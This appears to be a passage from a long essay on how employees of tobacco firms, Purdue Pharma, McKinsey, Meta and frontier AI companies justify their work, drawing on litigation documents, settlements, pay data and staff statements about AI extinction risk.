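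The whistleblowers told lawyers and regulators where to look. Williams's papers contained code words, such as "Zephyr" for cancer, and showed that Brown & Williamson's legal department was screening research. This helped anyone arguing that a company was using its lawyers to hide scientific evidence. Pringle also considers the papers crucial to an August 1996 verdict in which a Florida jury awarded $750,000 to a man with lung cancer who had smoked for 43 years.

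PBS's *Former Vice President, Brown & Williamson Tobacco* calls Wigand's testimony in the state cases the most important evidence from inside the industry. That may be right, but the states settled before any jury reached a verdict, so we can't tell how much the testimony mattered. Liggett, the first company to settle, did so for other reasons. It was the smallest of the major cigarette makers and could least afford a long legal fight. It began settling with states in 1996 and admitted a year later that smoking was addictive and caused cancer.

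The insiders' help to the FDA took much longer to have an effect. The agency claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given it that authority. Congress did not pass a law granting it until 2009.

Without DeNoble, Williams and Wigand, the states would probably still have forced out most of the record, but perhaps a few years later, and they might have won less money. This is a guess. Even a delay of two or three years would have mattered, because smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year.

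It is harder to say how many lives the disclosures saved. Moore credited Williams's papers with "dramatic declines" in smoking. In federal surveys, smoking among American adults fell from about 25 percent in 1994 to 21 percent in 2006, no faster than in earlier decades. Smoking among high school students fell much more, from 36 percent in 1997 to 23 percent in 2005. But the companies had raised their prices by 45 cents a pack when they settled in November 1998, and teenagers are especially sensitive to price. The settlement also banned billboards and cartoon characters. The whistleblowers deserve some credit for these changes, but only to the extent that they made the settlement bigger or brought it forward.

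### How British American Tobacco's managers explained it

Brown & Williamson belonged to British American Tobacco (BAT), and much of the research in Williams's papers came from the parent company. So by the time Research International held its confidential interviews with 12 senior BAT staff in December 1996, anyone could read their employer's secrets on the internet. Some of the managers defended cigarettes as a legal product, and one compared smoking to dressmaking on the grounds that no country had banned either.

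The managers did fault BAT for letting its critics set the terms of the debate. They believed the company was already "a good international citizen" and had failed to get this across. Most wanted it to do more to improve its image, partly for their own sake, because they sometimes met the friends and families of dead smokers outside work. Some refused to apologise, saying that they put so much time and effort into their jobs.

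Fooks and colleagues used these interviews and later company papers to build a three-stage model. First, managers resent the criticism and reject it with excuses such as that the product is legal. This leaves poor public relations as the obvious explanation for the company's loss of influence.

In the second stage they blame the critics and look for better ways to manage them. BAT staff described health campaigners as emotional extremists and a British parliamentary inquiry as a "kangaroo court". They planned to identify the people who most influenced BAT's business and score each person's attitude to the company and openness to changing their mind. They wanted to divide the groups that supported stricter regulation.

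In the third stage, the company builds the excuses into a public social responsibility programme. In its published principles, BAT said it would defend the rights of informed adults and support "balanced" regulation. It described secondhand smoke as an annoyance that "some public health authorities" considered a health concern.

The model describes one company, and its first stage depends on a market research firm's summary of 12 conversations. Some of the statements in BAT's principles that the researchers classify as excuses are about consumer rights, and a sincere liberal might have written them. The planning documents are more convincing, because BAT's staff wrote down what the programme was for. One document listed "increased marketing freedoms" among the programme's potential benefits.

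If this is how BAT's managers reacted, exposure did not make them reconsider whether to sell cigarettes. They had heard the accusations for years and already had answers. The leaked papers created a new problem because governments had stopped believing those answers.

### Philip Morris asks its employees for ideas

Philip Morris went further than BAT and changed what it told its own staff. McDaniel and Malone (2015), in *What Is Our Story?*, studied 200 internal documents, most from 1999 to 2002. In the mid-1990s the chief executive, Geoffrey Bible, had summed up the company's attitude as "If you're right, and you fight, you win!" From 1999 managers instead told employees that they worked for a responsible company that listened to its critics. In 2000 the company acknowledged that smoking caused disease and that nicotine was addictive.

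This was awkward for employees who had heard the opposite throughout their careers. A 1979 staff manual had called smoking and health "The Open Question". Managers now explained that the company's views had evolved and that it had fallen out of step with society. They did not tell employees that the company's scientists had known about the dangers for decades.

Many employees were unconvinced. In a 1998 survey, the staff of Philip Morris USA rated the company 3.8 out of 5 for social responsibility, but only 2.8 on whether they could believe what senior managers said. When the company showed employees an advertisement explaining that light cigarettes were no safer than others, most disliked it, and one asked, "Why are you trying to get rid of our customers?" Senior staff said some colleagues worried that preventing teenagers from smoking would put the company out of business. That worry was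 reasonable, since most smokers start as teenagers, and it suggests that these employees had a more accurate view of the business than the new story gave.

Other employees believed the new story. Philip Morris had set up a youth smoking prevention department under Carolyn Levy, who had tested nicotine-like drugs on rats at the company before DeNoble arrived. The department offered employees $250 and a plaque for any idea it used. From 1999 to 2002 it received between 180 and 240 suggestions and rewarded three: sponsoring a television documentary about raising resilient children, advertising a school course in an education newspaper, and sending leaflets to religious organisations.

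The rejected suggestions were often much bolder. One employee wanted Philip Morris to support a national minimum smoking age of 21. Others proposed a government card that people would need to buy tobacco, or fines and suspensions for shops that sold to children. One suggested that the company stop making cigarettes and close its factories. Reviewers marked most of the rejected ideas "currently out of scope", and McDaniel and Malone couldn't find out why.

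Not all of them were good ideas. One would have published the names of teenagers who lost a scholarship because they smoked, and another, fining shops, was something only governments could do. But Philip Morris could have supported a higher smoking age at any time. Its parent company, by then called Altria, did so in 2019, when politicians were alarmed about teenage vaping, and Congress raised the age to 21 that December.

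The employees with bold ideas had what Hirschman called voice, and their managers had asked them to use it, but the company could ignore them without consequence. It accepted suggestions that were unlikely to drive away many customers, while the changes that threatened sales came from courts and legislatures.

Philip Morris was a partial exception. From about 2001 it broke with its rivals and supported FDA regulation of cigarettes, and it backed the law that Congress passed in 2009. Some of the executives who argued for this may have sincerely wanted reform. But competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising make it harder for other brands to catch up with the market leader.

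These documents come from lawsuits and cover only a few years at two companies, so they could easily leave out a manager who quietly made a cigarette less harmful. Still, they give employees who hope to reform a company from inside a reason to ask early whether the change they want would reduce sales and, if so, who could make the company accept it.

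## Opioid sellers and social media designers, 1996 to 2026

People who sold opioid painkillers or designed social media apps could point to customers their product helped, which was much harder for cigarette makers. OxyContin can let a cancer patient sleep through the night, and Instagram can help a lonely teenager find friends. Whether such a product does more harm than good depends largely on who uses it and how much. Companies in both industries gave their staff targets for increasing use.

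### The case for OxyContin

Purdue Pharma, owned by the Sackler family, launched OxyContin in January 1996. The tablet released oxycodone, a strong opioid, over 12 hours, which made pain easier to manage than with earlier drugs, according to *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis*. Many doctors believed at the time that medicine had neglected pain. The original FDA-approved label said that slow absorption was believed to reduce the risk of abuse, so a sales representative who repeated this to a doctor in 1997 had a good excuse.

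Anyone who crushed an OxyContin tablet got the 12-hour dose at once. *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* recounts that tests before the launch had shown that crushing a tablet made 68 percent of its oxycodone available. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to falsely marketing OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. Three executives also pleaded guilty and paid $34.5 million in fines. After that, sellers could not easily claim that the drug's dangers were unknown.

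The best evidence that Purdue's marketing caused deaths comes from a comparison between states. A few states made doctors fill in a triplicate form whenever they prescribed a strong opioid. Purdue's own surveys suggested that the forms discouraged doctors, and the company marketed OxyContin less in those states. The economist Abby Alpert and colleagues found that overdose deaths then grew much more slowly there than elsewhere.

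Purdue Pharma (2019) denied that it was to blame for the epidemic, complaining that Massachusetts, which was suing it, was trying to "blame it for the entire opioid crisis" without showing that its conduct had caused the harm. The company often pointed out that its drugs made up less than 2 percent of American opioid prescriptions. Other companies did sell opioids, and many later victims died from heroin or illegal fentanyl. But a prescription count gives a few days of weak pills the same weight as a month of the strongest OxyContin.

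### Paid by the prescription

Purdue expanded its sales force from 318 to 671 after the launch. According to *Harmful Marketing*, the average salary was $55,000 and annual bonuses ranged from $15,000 to $240,000, so the largest bonuses were more than four times the average salary.

The fullest account of how they worked is a Massachusetts Attorney General's complaint, released in full in January 2019, that covers the years after the guilty plea. The state's lawyers chose damaging passages, and Purdue's bankruptcy stopped the case before a court could test the allegations. But the complaint quotes many of the company's emails, plans and sales notes, which are harder to dismiss than the lawyers' description of them.

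Purdue's managers gave each sales representative a list of doctors and judged the representative by how much those doctors prescribed. The most successful won bonuses and prizes, while those who sold too little went on probation and could lose their jobs. In 2013 managers planned to review staff by sales rank, concentrating on the bottom tenth. Purdue also raised its national target for visits to prescribers from 545,000 in 2010 to 712,000 in 2011. It expected each representative to make about 1,540 visits a year, or about seven every working day.

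Training focused on what to say during these visits. Staff practised a "titration message" for persuading doctors to raise the dose. They carried profiles of invented elderly patients, with staged photographs, and one representative said that a profile "brings the heart into it". A manager praised another representative for snapping her fingers at a doctor who had strayed off topic.

For many years Purdue calculated sales credit in units of 20 milligrams, so representatives got the most credit for the patients on the highest doses, who were in the most danger. A representative who got a patient moved from 40-milligram to 80-milligram tablets doubled the credit for that patient. One patient of Purdue's top prescriber in Massachusetts took twenty-four 80-milligram tablets a day, or 96 units, compared with two units for someone taking two 20-milligram tablets a day.

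Purdue had dropped this system by 2014, when its head of sales, Russell Gasdia, suggested bringing it back even though he acknowledged in an email that it could lead to "reps inappropriately promoting the 'higher doses'".

Not everyone in the sales force knew as much as Gasdia. A Massachusetts representative testified that he knew of no risk in moving patients to a higher dose. If that was true, he could have sold the drug for years without knowing one of its main dangers, though it's hard to see why he never asked. The state alleges that Gasdia intended his staff not to warn doctors. As at the tobacco companies, executives could benefit from their employees' ignorance.

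### How a warning sign became a reason to prescribe more

Doctors learn to suspect addiction when a patient watches the clock for the next dose, asks for early refills or lies to get more. Purdue offered another explanation in its pamphlets. It said that patients with "pseudoaddiction" only seem addicted because their doctors haven't treated their pain adequately, and that they need a higher dose.

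The idea had some basis. Two doctors had introduced the term in 1989 after treating a 17-year-old with leukaemia whose hospital gave him too little pain relief. Some patients do plead for drugs because they are in severe pain, and it is cruel for a doctor to treat them as addicts.

Purdue gave doctors an unreliable way to distinguish pseudoaddiction from addiction. One pamphlet explained that in pseudoaddiction "the behaviors resolve when the pain is effectively treated". But an addicted patient who gets a bigger dose may also stop asking for more, at least for a while, so doctors using this test would often mistake addiction for pseudoaddiction. If the patient asked again later, the doctor could conclude that the dose was still too low. The Massachusetts Attorney General found no scientific evidence for a separate diagnosis in the literature that Purdue cited, and says all of that literature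 came from people or organisations with financial links to the company.

In Bandura's terms, pseudoaddiction combined a euphemism with a moral justification. It let a representative respond to a report of drug-seeking by asking the doctor to prescribe more, and feel that they were standing up for a patient in pain.

### The representatives who reported doctors

Some sales staff objected, usually to a particular doctor rather than to the drug. They could file a "Report of Concern" with Purdue, which then decided whether they should keep visiting the doctor. Staff raised concerns about Yoon Choi, a doctor in Brockton, in 2012 and 2014. Both times Purdue told them they could keep promoting opioids to him. The state medical board suspended his licence in 2017 after finding him negligent in several cases, including those of a mother and son who had both died of overdoses.

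Fathalla Mashali ran pain clinics in Massachusetts and Rhode Island. In January 2012, a Purdue representative reported that federal drug agents were investigating him, and soon afterwards that he was charging patients $300 in cash. In 2013, another representative wrote that patients were bringing folding chairs because 35 or more might be waiting, and "I've already reported him to Purdue several times." In July of that year, 18 months after the first formal report, the company told its staff to stop promoting opioids to him. Seventeen patients to whom he had prescribed Purdue's opioids died of overdoses.

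These employees could object to what the company was doing, which Hirschman called voice, but objecting could cost them money. Mashali was the largest prescriber of OxyContin in his sales district, and when he began taking patients off opioids, the representatives were "nervous of what it would do to their business". Some representatives probably felt both worries at once. Most seem to have kept selling while they waited for an answer, and by then company representatives had visited Mashali more than 150 times.

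Purdue acted faster after a new representative visited Fernando Jayma in Ludlow in 2013 and reported that the police had come to his office about stolen prescription pads. The company stopped promoting opioids to him, and within six months his prescriptions for its drugs fell by 99 percent. The drop may show how much the sales visits had increased his prescribing, but pharmacies were already turning his patients away, which could also have contributed.

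### McKinsey's advice

The consulting firm McKinsey worked on 75 projects for Purdue between 2004 and 2019. Its consultants didn't make OxyContin or sell it to doctors, so they could tell themselves that they were only analysing a market and that the client would decide what to do.

In 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush, and sales immediately began to fall. Purdue studied the decline and attributed much of it to fewer prescriptions for people who were abusing the drug and to tighter safeguards against unnecessary prescribing. Anyone who sold OxyContin to help patients in pain should have welcomed this. Purdue instead hired McKinsey in 2013 to find ways to increase revenue, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations into McKinsey* (2024).

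McKinsey proposed to "turbocharge" Purdue's sales by concentrating on doctors who already prescribed a lot. Some of these doctors were prescribing opioids for unsafe and medically unnecessary uses. According to the Massachusetts complaint, McKinsey cited as an example a doctor in Wareham who wrote 167 more OxyContin prescriptions after sales representatives visited more often. The consultants told Purdue that "hundreds of millions, not tens of millions" of dollars were at stake.

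The consultants were closer to the harm than their job titles suggest. Several accompanied sales representatives on their rounds, and one wrote, about a pharmacist who had a gun and was shaking, that "abuse is definitely a huge issue". That consultant could not later claim to be unaware of the problem. The consultants seem to have treated the note as market information.

A later McKinsey presentation similarly treated overdoses as a marketing expense. Documents from Purdue's bankruptcy show that in 2017 the consultants proposed paying pharmacy chains and insurers a rebate when their customers overdosed or became addicted. They estimated that CVS would have 2,484 such customers, and that rebates of $14,810 each would cost Purdue $36.8 million in 2019. CVS said it never received any such payment.

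In December 2024 McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to end the federal criminal and civil investigations. That was about seven times the $93 million Purdue had paid it over 15 years. The Justice Department said this was the first time a consulting firm had been held criminally responsible for advice that led a client to commit a crime. But prosecutors deferred the charges for five years, and McKinsey can avoid a conviction if it keeps to the terms of the agreement.

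In July 2018 one senior partner, Martin Elling, emailed a colleague about "eliminating all our documents and emails", and investigators found that he had removed Purdue files from his laptop. He pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, and in 2025 a judge sentenced him to six months in prison for destroying records, not for helping to sell the drug.

### What happened to Purdue

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019 and pleaded guilty to federal crimes again in 2020. It admitted paying doctors through a speakers' programme to prescribe its drugs, and misleading the government about its efforts to keep them off the black market. Prosecutors charged only the company. When Judge Madeline Cox Arleo sentenced it in April 2026, she said she had sent drug dealers to prison for selling OxyContin, but the people who started the epidemic would serve no time (Mulvihill, 2026, *OxyContin maker Purdue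 Pharma set to dissolve*).

Purdue closed on 1 May 2026 under a $7.4 billion settlement. A new company, Knoa Pharma, took over its business and is supposed to use it to combat the opioid crisis. The Sacklers will pay up to $7 billion over 15 years. They received about $10.7 billion from Purdue between 2008 and 2018, and say nearly half of it went on taxes. Individual victims who can prove they took the drug can expect about $8,000 to $16,000 each. In October a judge refused to stop the sale of Richard Sackler's Connecticut mansion to help pay for the settlement, according to Colliander (2026), in *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*.

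The settlement also requires the release of millions of Purdue's documents, much as the tobacco settlements did. The documents may show how many employees raised objections that never reached a prosecutor.

### What Meta's researchers told one another

Staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, studied what their products did to teenagers. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager who had recently left the company, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to *The Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the US securities regulator. One slide, from 2019, read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

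The company, then still called Facebook, replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body image issues. If half of all girls had such issues, for example, the figure would amount to one girl in six overall. The company also said that on 11 of the 12 problems in one survey, such as loneliness and sadness, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Girls' opinions about what makes them feel bad also don't prove the cause. Still, the research was the company's own, and the public hadn't seen it.

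In November 2025, school districts and other plaintiffs suing the social media companies filed a brief full of internal messages. One Instagram researcher wrote that "IG is a drug", and a colleague replied, "We're basically pushers." The colleague began with "LOL", and people also joke about being addicted to coffee, so the exchange is weak evidence that either believed they were doing something terrible. Meta accused the plaintiffs of cherry-picking quotations.

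The same brief described a more informative episode from 2020, when Meta and the survey company Nielsen studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week. The participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and later said the method was flawed, because people who expected to feel better without Facebook might report feeling better regardless of its real effect. This is a serious objection, since the participants knew they had stopped using Facebook. But some staff thought the result was sound, and one compared keeping quiet about it to what the tobacco companies had done.

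### How large is the harm?

Outside researchers disagree too. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation* that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the rise in teenage depression since the early 2010s. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that hundreds of researchers had looked for such large effects and had mostly found small, mixed or no associations.

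The best-known small estimate comes from Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, whose 2019 analysis of surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and others objected that the analysis combined boys with girls and social media with television, and that the link is stronger for girls who use social media heavily. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the apps made girls unhappy, since unhappy girls may spend more time on them.

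Experiments deal with that problem. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to leave it for four weeks. Their well-being improved by a small but real amount, about 0.09 standard deviations. But the study covered adults who left one app for a month, so it can't show how years of using several apps affect a 13-year-old.

A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a few people. If social media made one teenager in 50 worse off by a full standard deviation, which is a lot, and had no effect on anyone else, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations. Many studies would miss a change that small, but half a million of the roughly 25 million Americans aged 12 to 17 would be seriously unhappy. The same average could also mean that nearly everyone is very slightly worse off.

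A designer at Instagram was in a different position from someone who managed sales at Purdue after 2007. The designer had good reason to suspect that the product hurt some teenagers, but could reasonably doubt that it did more harm than good.

### The trials of 2026

Jury verdicts and settlements have since cost the companies a great deal of money, but they have not resolved the scientific question. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury decided that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Associated Press article *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed in July.

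In August Meta settled with nearly every state, ending a federal trial before Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was due to testify. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) put the cost at $17 billion, and later reports put it at up to $18 billion. Meta also agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers.

Two more teenagers' cases were due for trial in Los Angeles in October. Both teenagers had already settled with TikTok and YouTube, and both settled with Meta around the start of the trial, which left Snapchat's maker, Snap, as the only defendant. Thousands of other cases are pending. The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people and say they have worked to make the platforms safe, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

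In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech. It was the largest penalty of the year, but it had little to do with the conduct described above. Meta said it would appeal.

A jury in a case like the one in Los Angeles decides whether a company was careless and harmed one person, not what its product does to everyone. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because trials are expensive and embarrassing. The verdict still weakens one defence, because most of the jurors, who had no stake in the industry, heard Meta's side and concluded that it had not taken enough care.

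### When a number replaces the question

Purdue and Meta had very different staff and products, but both managed employees by targets. An employee can more easily tell whether a target is being met than whether the work is doing good. At Purdue the target was for doctors to prescribe more, and at a social media company it is often for people to use the app more.

Prescriptions and use are reasonable things to measure, because more prescriptions for a drug that relieves pain may mean less pain, and people tend to spend time on things they enjoy. But the total rises by the same amount whether a prescription goes to a cancer patient or an addict, and whether a girl stays on Instagram because she is having fun or because she can't stop. Someone who sees only the total can't tell these cases apart and gets the same reward either way.

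People then start to talk about the sales target in terms of right and wrong. In 2012 Gasdia told his managers that the number of sales presentations was "unacceptable and a significant concern". In 2010 Purdue's staff sent the board a list, code-named Region Zero, of doctors they suspected of improper prescribing, with the number of prescriptions and the revenue from each doctor. One Massachusetts doctor on the list had brought in $392,505 in two years. The board could have seen from these figures how urgently it needed to act, but it could also see how much revenue Purdue would lose if it did.

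At Meta, staff test a change by showing it to a random sample of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. The comparison shows lost activity within days, but it doesn't show eating disorders, which may take months to develop. According to the plaintiffs' 2025 brief, Meta's researchers recommended in 2019 that all teenagers' accounts be private by default, so that strangers couldn't easily contact them. The growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year as a result. Instagram made new accounts private for under-16s in 2021, but didn't extend this to teenagers generally until 2024.

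Haugen told the Senate in 2021 that "the metrics make the decision" and that letting them do so was itself a decision, for which Zuckerberg was responsible. One of her documents, about proposals in 2020 to reduce the spread of false information, summarized Zuckerberg's view that the company wouldn't adopt one "if there was a material tradeoff" with its main measure of likes, comments and shares.

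Working to a target is a more ordinary route to moral disengagement than most of those Bandura described. Nobody has to dehumanise a patient or a teenager, because neither appears on the dashboard. It resembles the routine that stopped Dennis Gioia from seeing a moral question in the Pinto reports, except that people with targets are also paid to follow the routine.

Purdue tied its sales representatives' pay to prescriptions written by doctors they knew personally, and some representatives saw the queues of patients. A designer at Meta might change one button for hundreds of millions of strangers. The representatives therefore had more chance than the designer to notice the harm, but also more reason to ignore it.

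Companies can measure harm as well. In 2021 Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director working as a consultant for Instagram, sent Zuckerberg the results of a survey of Instagram users. About one in eight of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received an unwanted sexual advance in the previous week. Meta objected that such surveys measure perceptions, but companies use many surveys of this kind to improve their products. Béjar wanted the company to set goals for reducing these experiences, and he told Congress in 2023 that it hadn't acted on his warning.

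Under Purdue's settlement, the reorganised company may not base bonuses on opioid sales, according to HMP Global Learning Network. This removes one reason to sell more opioids, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to look for patients who are in trouble.

### Vardi asks whether to work for Big Tech

Computing professionals had already argued about particular projects, such as Google's military contracts, but Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, came to question working for the companies at all. In 2019 he had dismissed talk of an ethics crisis in computing and written that if people disliked companies that profit from surveillance, the remedy was regulation. In *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, he still wanted regulation but now thought that workers also had to ask whether it was ethical to work for Big Tech.

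Vardi started from the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, which asks members to consistently support the public good. He thought most people would agree that working for Big Tobacco fails this test. His answer about Big Tech was "It depends." His example was Uber under its co-founder Travis Kalanick, when many employees knew the company was skirting regulations and dismissing safety problems but kept working there.

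Vardi concluded that most Big Tech workers don't seem to ask themselves hard questions, and quoted Upton Sinclair's remark that a man will struggle to understand something if his salary depends on his not understanding it. Vardi offered no survey to support this, and it is easy to assume wrongly that other people aren't thinking about ethics. The Livermore weapons designers each told Gusterson that they thought about ethics but their colleagues didn't. Tech workers may also be asking the questions privately and deciding to stay.

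One reader replied that Vardi was unfairly blaming individuals, who have limited options and would face similar problems in other industries. That defence applies better to someone supporting a family on a work visa than to a senior engineer whom several companies would like to hire.

Another reader, who had spent 17 years at Google before moving to Meta, gave a stronger defence. The reader argued that billions of people like these services and get value from them every day. Advertising had also paid for newspapers and broadcasting, the reader said, and without it more good information would disappear behind paywalls. The reader had found jobs at both companies protecting users or complying with the law, and believed people could improve the companies from inside.

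These are good reasons to think that some jobs at Meta or Google do more good than harm, even if some of the companies' products don't. But the reader admitted that these jobs were "not the easiest way to get promoted". A company can pay people well to protect users and still promote the people who raise its main metrics. Anyone in such a job could ask what happened the last time a safety proposal threatened a growth target. Instagram, for example, delayed private teenage accounts by about five years.

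## How AI companies recruit and how their staff justify staying, 2015 to 2026

Many people who joined OpenAI or Anthropic already believed that advanced AI might kill everyone, and some joined because of that belief. By contrast, someone who joined Instagram in its early years probably didn't expect it to make teenagers unhappy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are frontier AI companies, meaning they train the most capable AI models.

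### The danger as a reason to join

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders said they would develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole, without having to earn a return for investors. Earlier that year one of them, Sam Altman, had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May he wrote in an email to Elon Musk, another of the founders, that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

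A researcher who shared Altman's fear could see a job at OpenAI as a way to reduce the danger. Others came for the colleagues and the freedom to publish. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founding researchers, told Wired that he had turned down "borderline crazy" offers of two or three times his market value. But OpenAI paid well. It paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to its tax filings.

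In 2021 seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. Anthropic then attracted others who shared their concerns. In May 2024 it hired Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems. Fortune (2024) reported that taking AI's dangers seriously had become a way to attract talent, and that Anthropic had benefited most.

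Some of the people who most feared AI were among the keenest to work on it at AI companies, whereas Schneider and colleagues found in Zurich that the people who minded harmful work most tended to avoid it. Their concern about AI is probably sincere, since many of them had it before anyone paid them. But a company can recruit such people by talking about the danger, whether or not it then lets them do much about it. The career advice charity 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles instead.

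### Pay and share sales

By 2025 jobs at AI companies were among the best paid in the world. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee that year, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* put this at about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before they went public. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculated from the company's prospectus that Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per person per month.

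Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) divided the value of employees' options and share awards by the 5,300 staff, which gave an average of $43.9 million each. A typical employee will receive less, because the calculation ignores tax and the price staff must pay to exercise their options, and because a small group of early employees raises the average. At least 400 early hires will have $100 million or more, according to Fore's *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (2026).

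Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35 percent after Anthropic reports its 2026 earnings. An employee with the average holding could have sold $4.4 million on the first day and can sell about $15 million more a few months later, leaving $24 million.

Staff at both companies had been able to sell some shares before this. According to *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge* (Goldman, 2024), about 400 current and former OpenAI employees could each sell up to $10 million in shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank in December 2024. *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Smalera, 2026) reported that more than 600 sold $6.6 billion in shares between them in October 2025, and about 75 reached the $30 million limit. Anthropic held a sale in April 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion, less than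 a quarter of the valuation investors paid seven months later.

Most of the pay in these figures probably reflects a shortage of skilled people rather than an immorality premium, meaning extra pay for work seen as immoral. Meta, whose chief AI scientist dismissed the risk of extinction, reportedly offered one researcher more than $1 billion. That researcher left after a year, so even very high pay doesn't always keep people at a company.

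Employees who leave a company usually lose any shares that haven't vested, which gives them a reason to stay. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares start to vest only after six months. People who own shares also have a reason to hope that nobody slows the company down, even after they leave. Selling the shares weakens both effects. An engineer with $4 million in the bank can afford to resign on principle, which few people at Convair or Purdue could.

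### Advice to worried people

The charity 80,000 Hours has sent people to these companies, with warnings. Its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, published in June 2023 and last substantially updated in August 2024, gives the recommendation "it's complicated." The charity favours jobs in safety research, in protecting models from theft and in setting the rules for releasing them. It advises readers to avoid most other jobs, including sales and fundraising, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about them. It argues that most jobs speed up AI development and leave less time to make it safe.

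In its guide, 80,000 Hours also rejects the excuse that someone else would do the work. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that AI companies are short of talent, so an extra recruit probably means that more work gets done. 80,000 Hours warns that high pay makes it hard to leave and that colleagues may change a person's views for bad reasons. It tells readers to keep friends and savings outside the company and be ready to quit. It also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who wrote an article it recommends, co-founded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president.

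In late 2026 the charity's advice became more urgent. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* told staff at frontier AI companies that they had "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon." Its podcast host Rob Wiblin said in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that AI systems might be doing all the work of building better AI by the following summer. Staff would have much less power to object once their employers no longer needed them, so Wiblin wanted more of them to speak up while companies were still competing to hire them.

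Some critics think the advice got the direction of influence wrong. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Holly Elmore (2025) wrote that one idealist joining a company of 1,000 people would not change it, and that "The influence goes entirely the other way." In 2016 she had thought that safety-minded people should join OpenAI, but she changed her mind once chatbots became valuable and companies began to race. She worried most that people who work at these companies, or hope to, stop warning the public.

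Another critic, Oliver Habryka, had objected two years earlier to the safety jobs themselves. In a comment on *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Eevee, 2023), he argued that a company can label a job "AI safety" when its main result is more revenue. Another commenter recalled a party conversation with an Anthropic developer who put the chance of doom at 50 percent, worked on making models more capable and seemed to have given safety little thought. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that a person can say the chance of doom is high without acting on it.

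The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to Elmore that the idea of inevitable corruption didn't match what he had seen, and that working at a frontier company can give someone the knowledge and standing to warn people. Neither of them offered systematic evidence. Another reader pointed out that most people think they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of them all.

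### What staff say they believe

In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of AI, two colleagues who stayed at the company publicly agreed with much of his warning. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads its alignment science research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

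Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years. He added, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He said the companies continue developing it because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers.

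Critics told Axios that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. Employees who own shares do have a reason to say that AI is powerful. But Hubinger had little financial reason to announce, two months before his company went public, that it had no plan for controlling AI. If extinction were mainly a sales pitch, Anthropic would presumably use it on investors too, but Mowshowitz found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the prospectus mentioned the risk only briefly and played it down.

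Two people can't represent thousands, though, and there is little survey evidence to check their views against. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Most of those researchers didn't work at frontier companies. Reporters hear more worry from insiders. Axios spoke to dozens over several months and found them increasingly scared, but frightened people may be more willing to talk.

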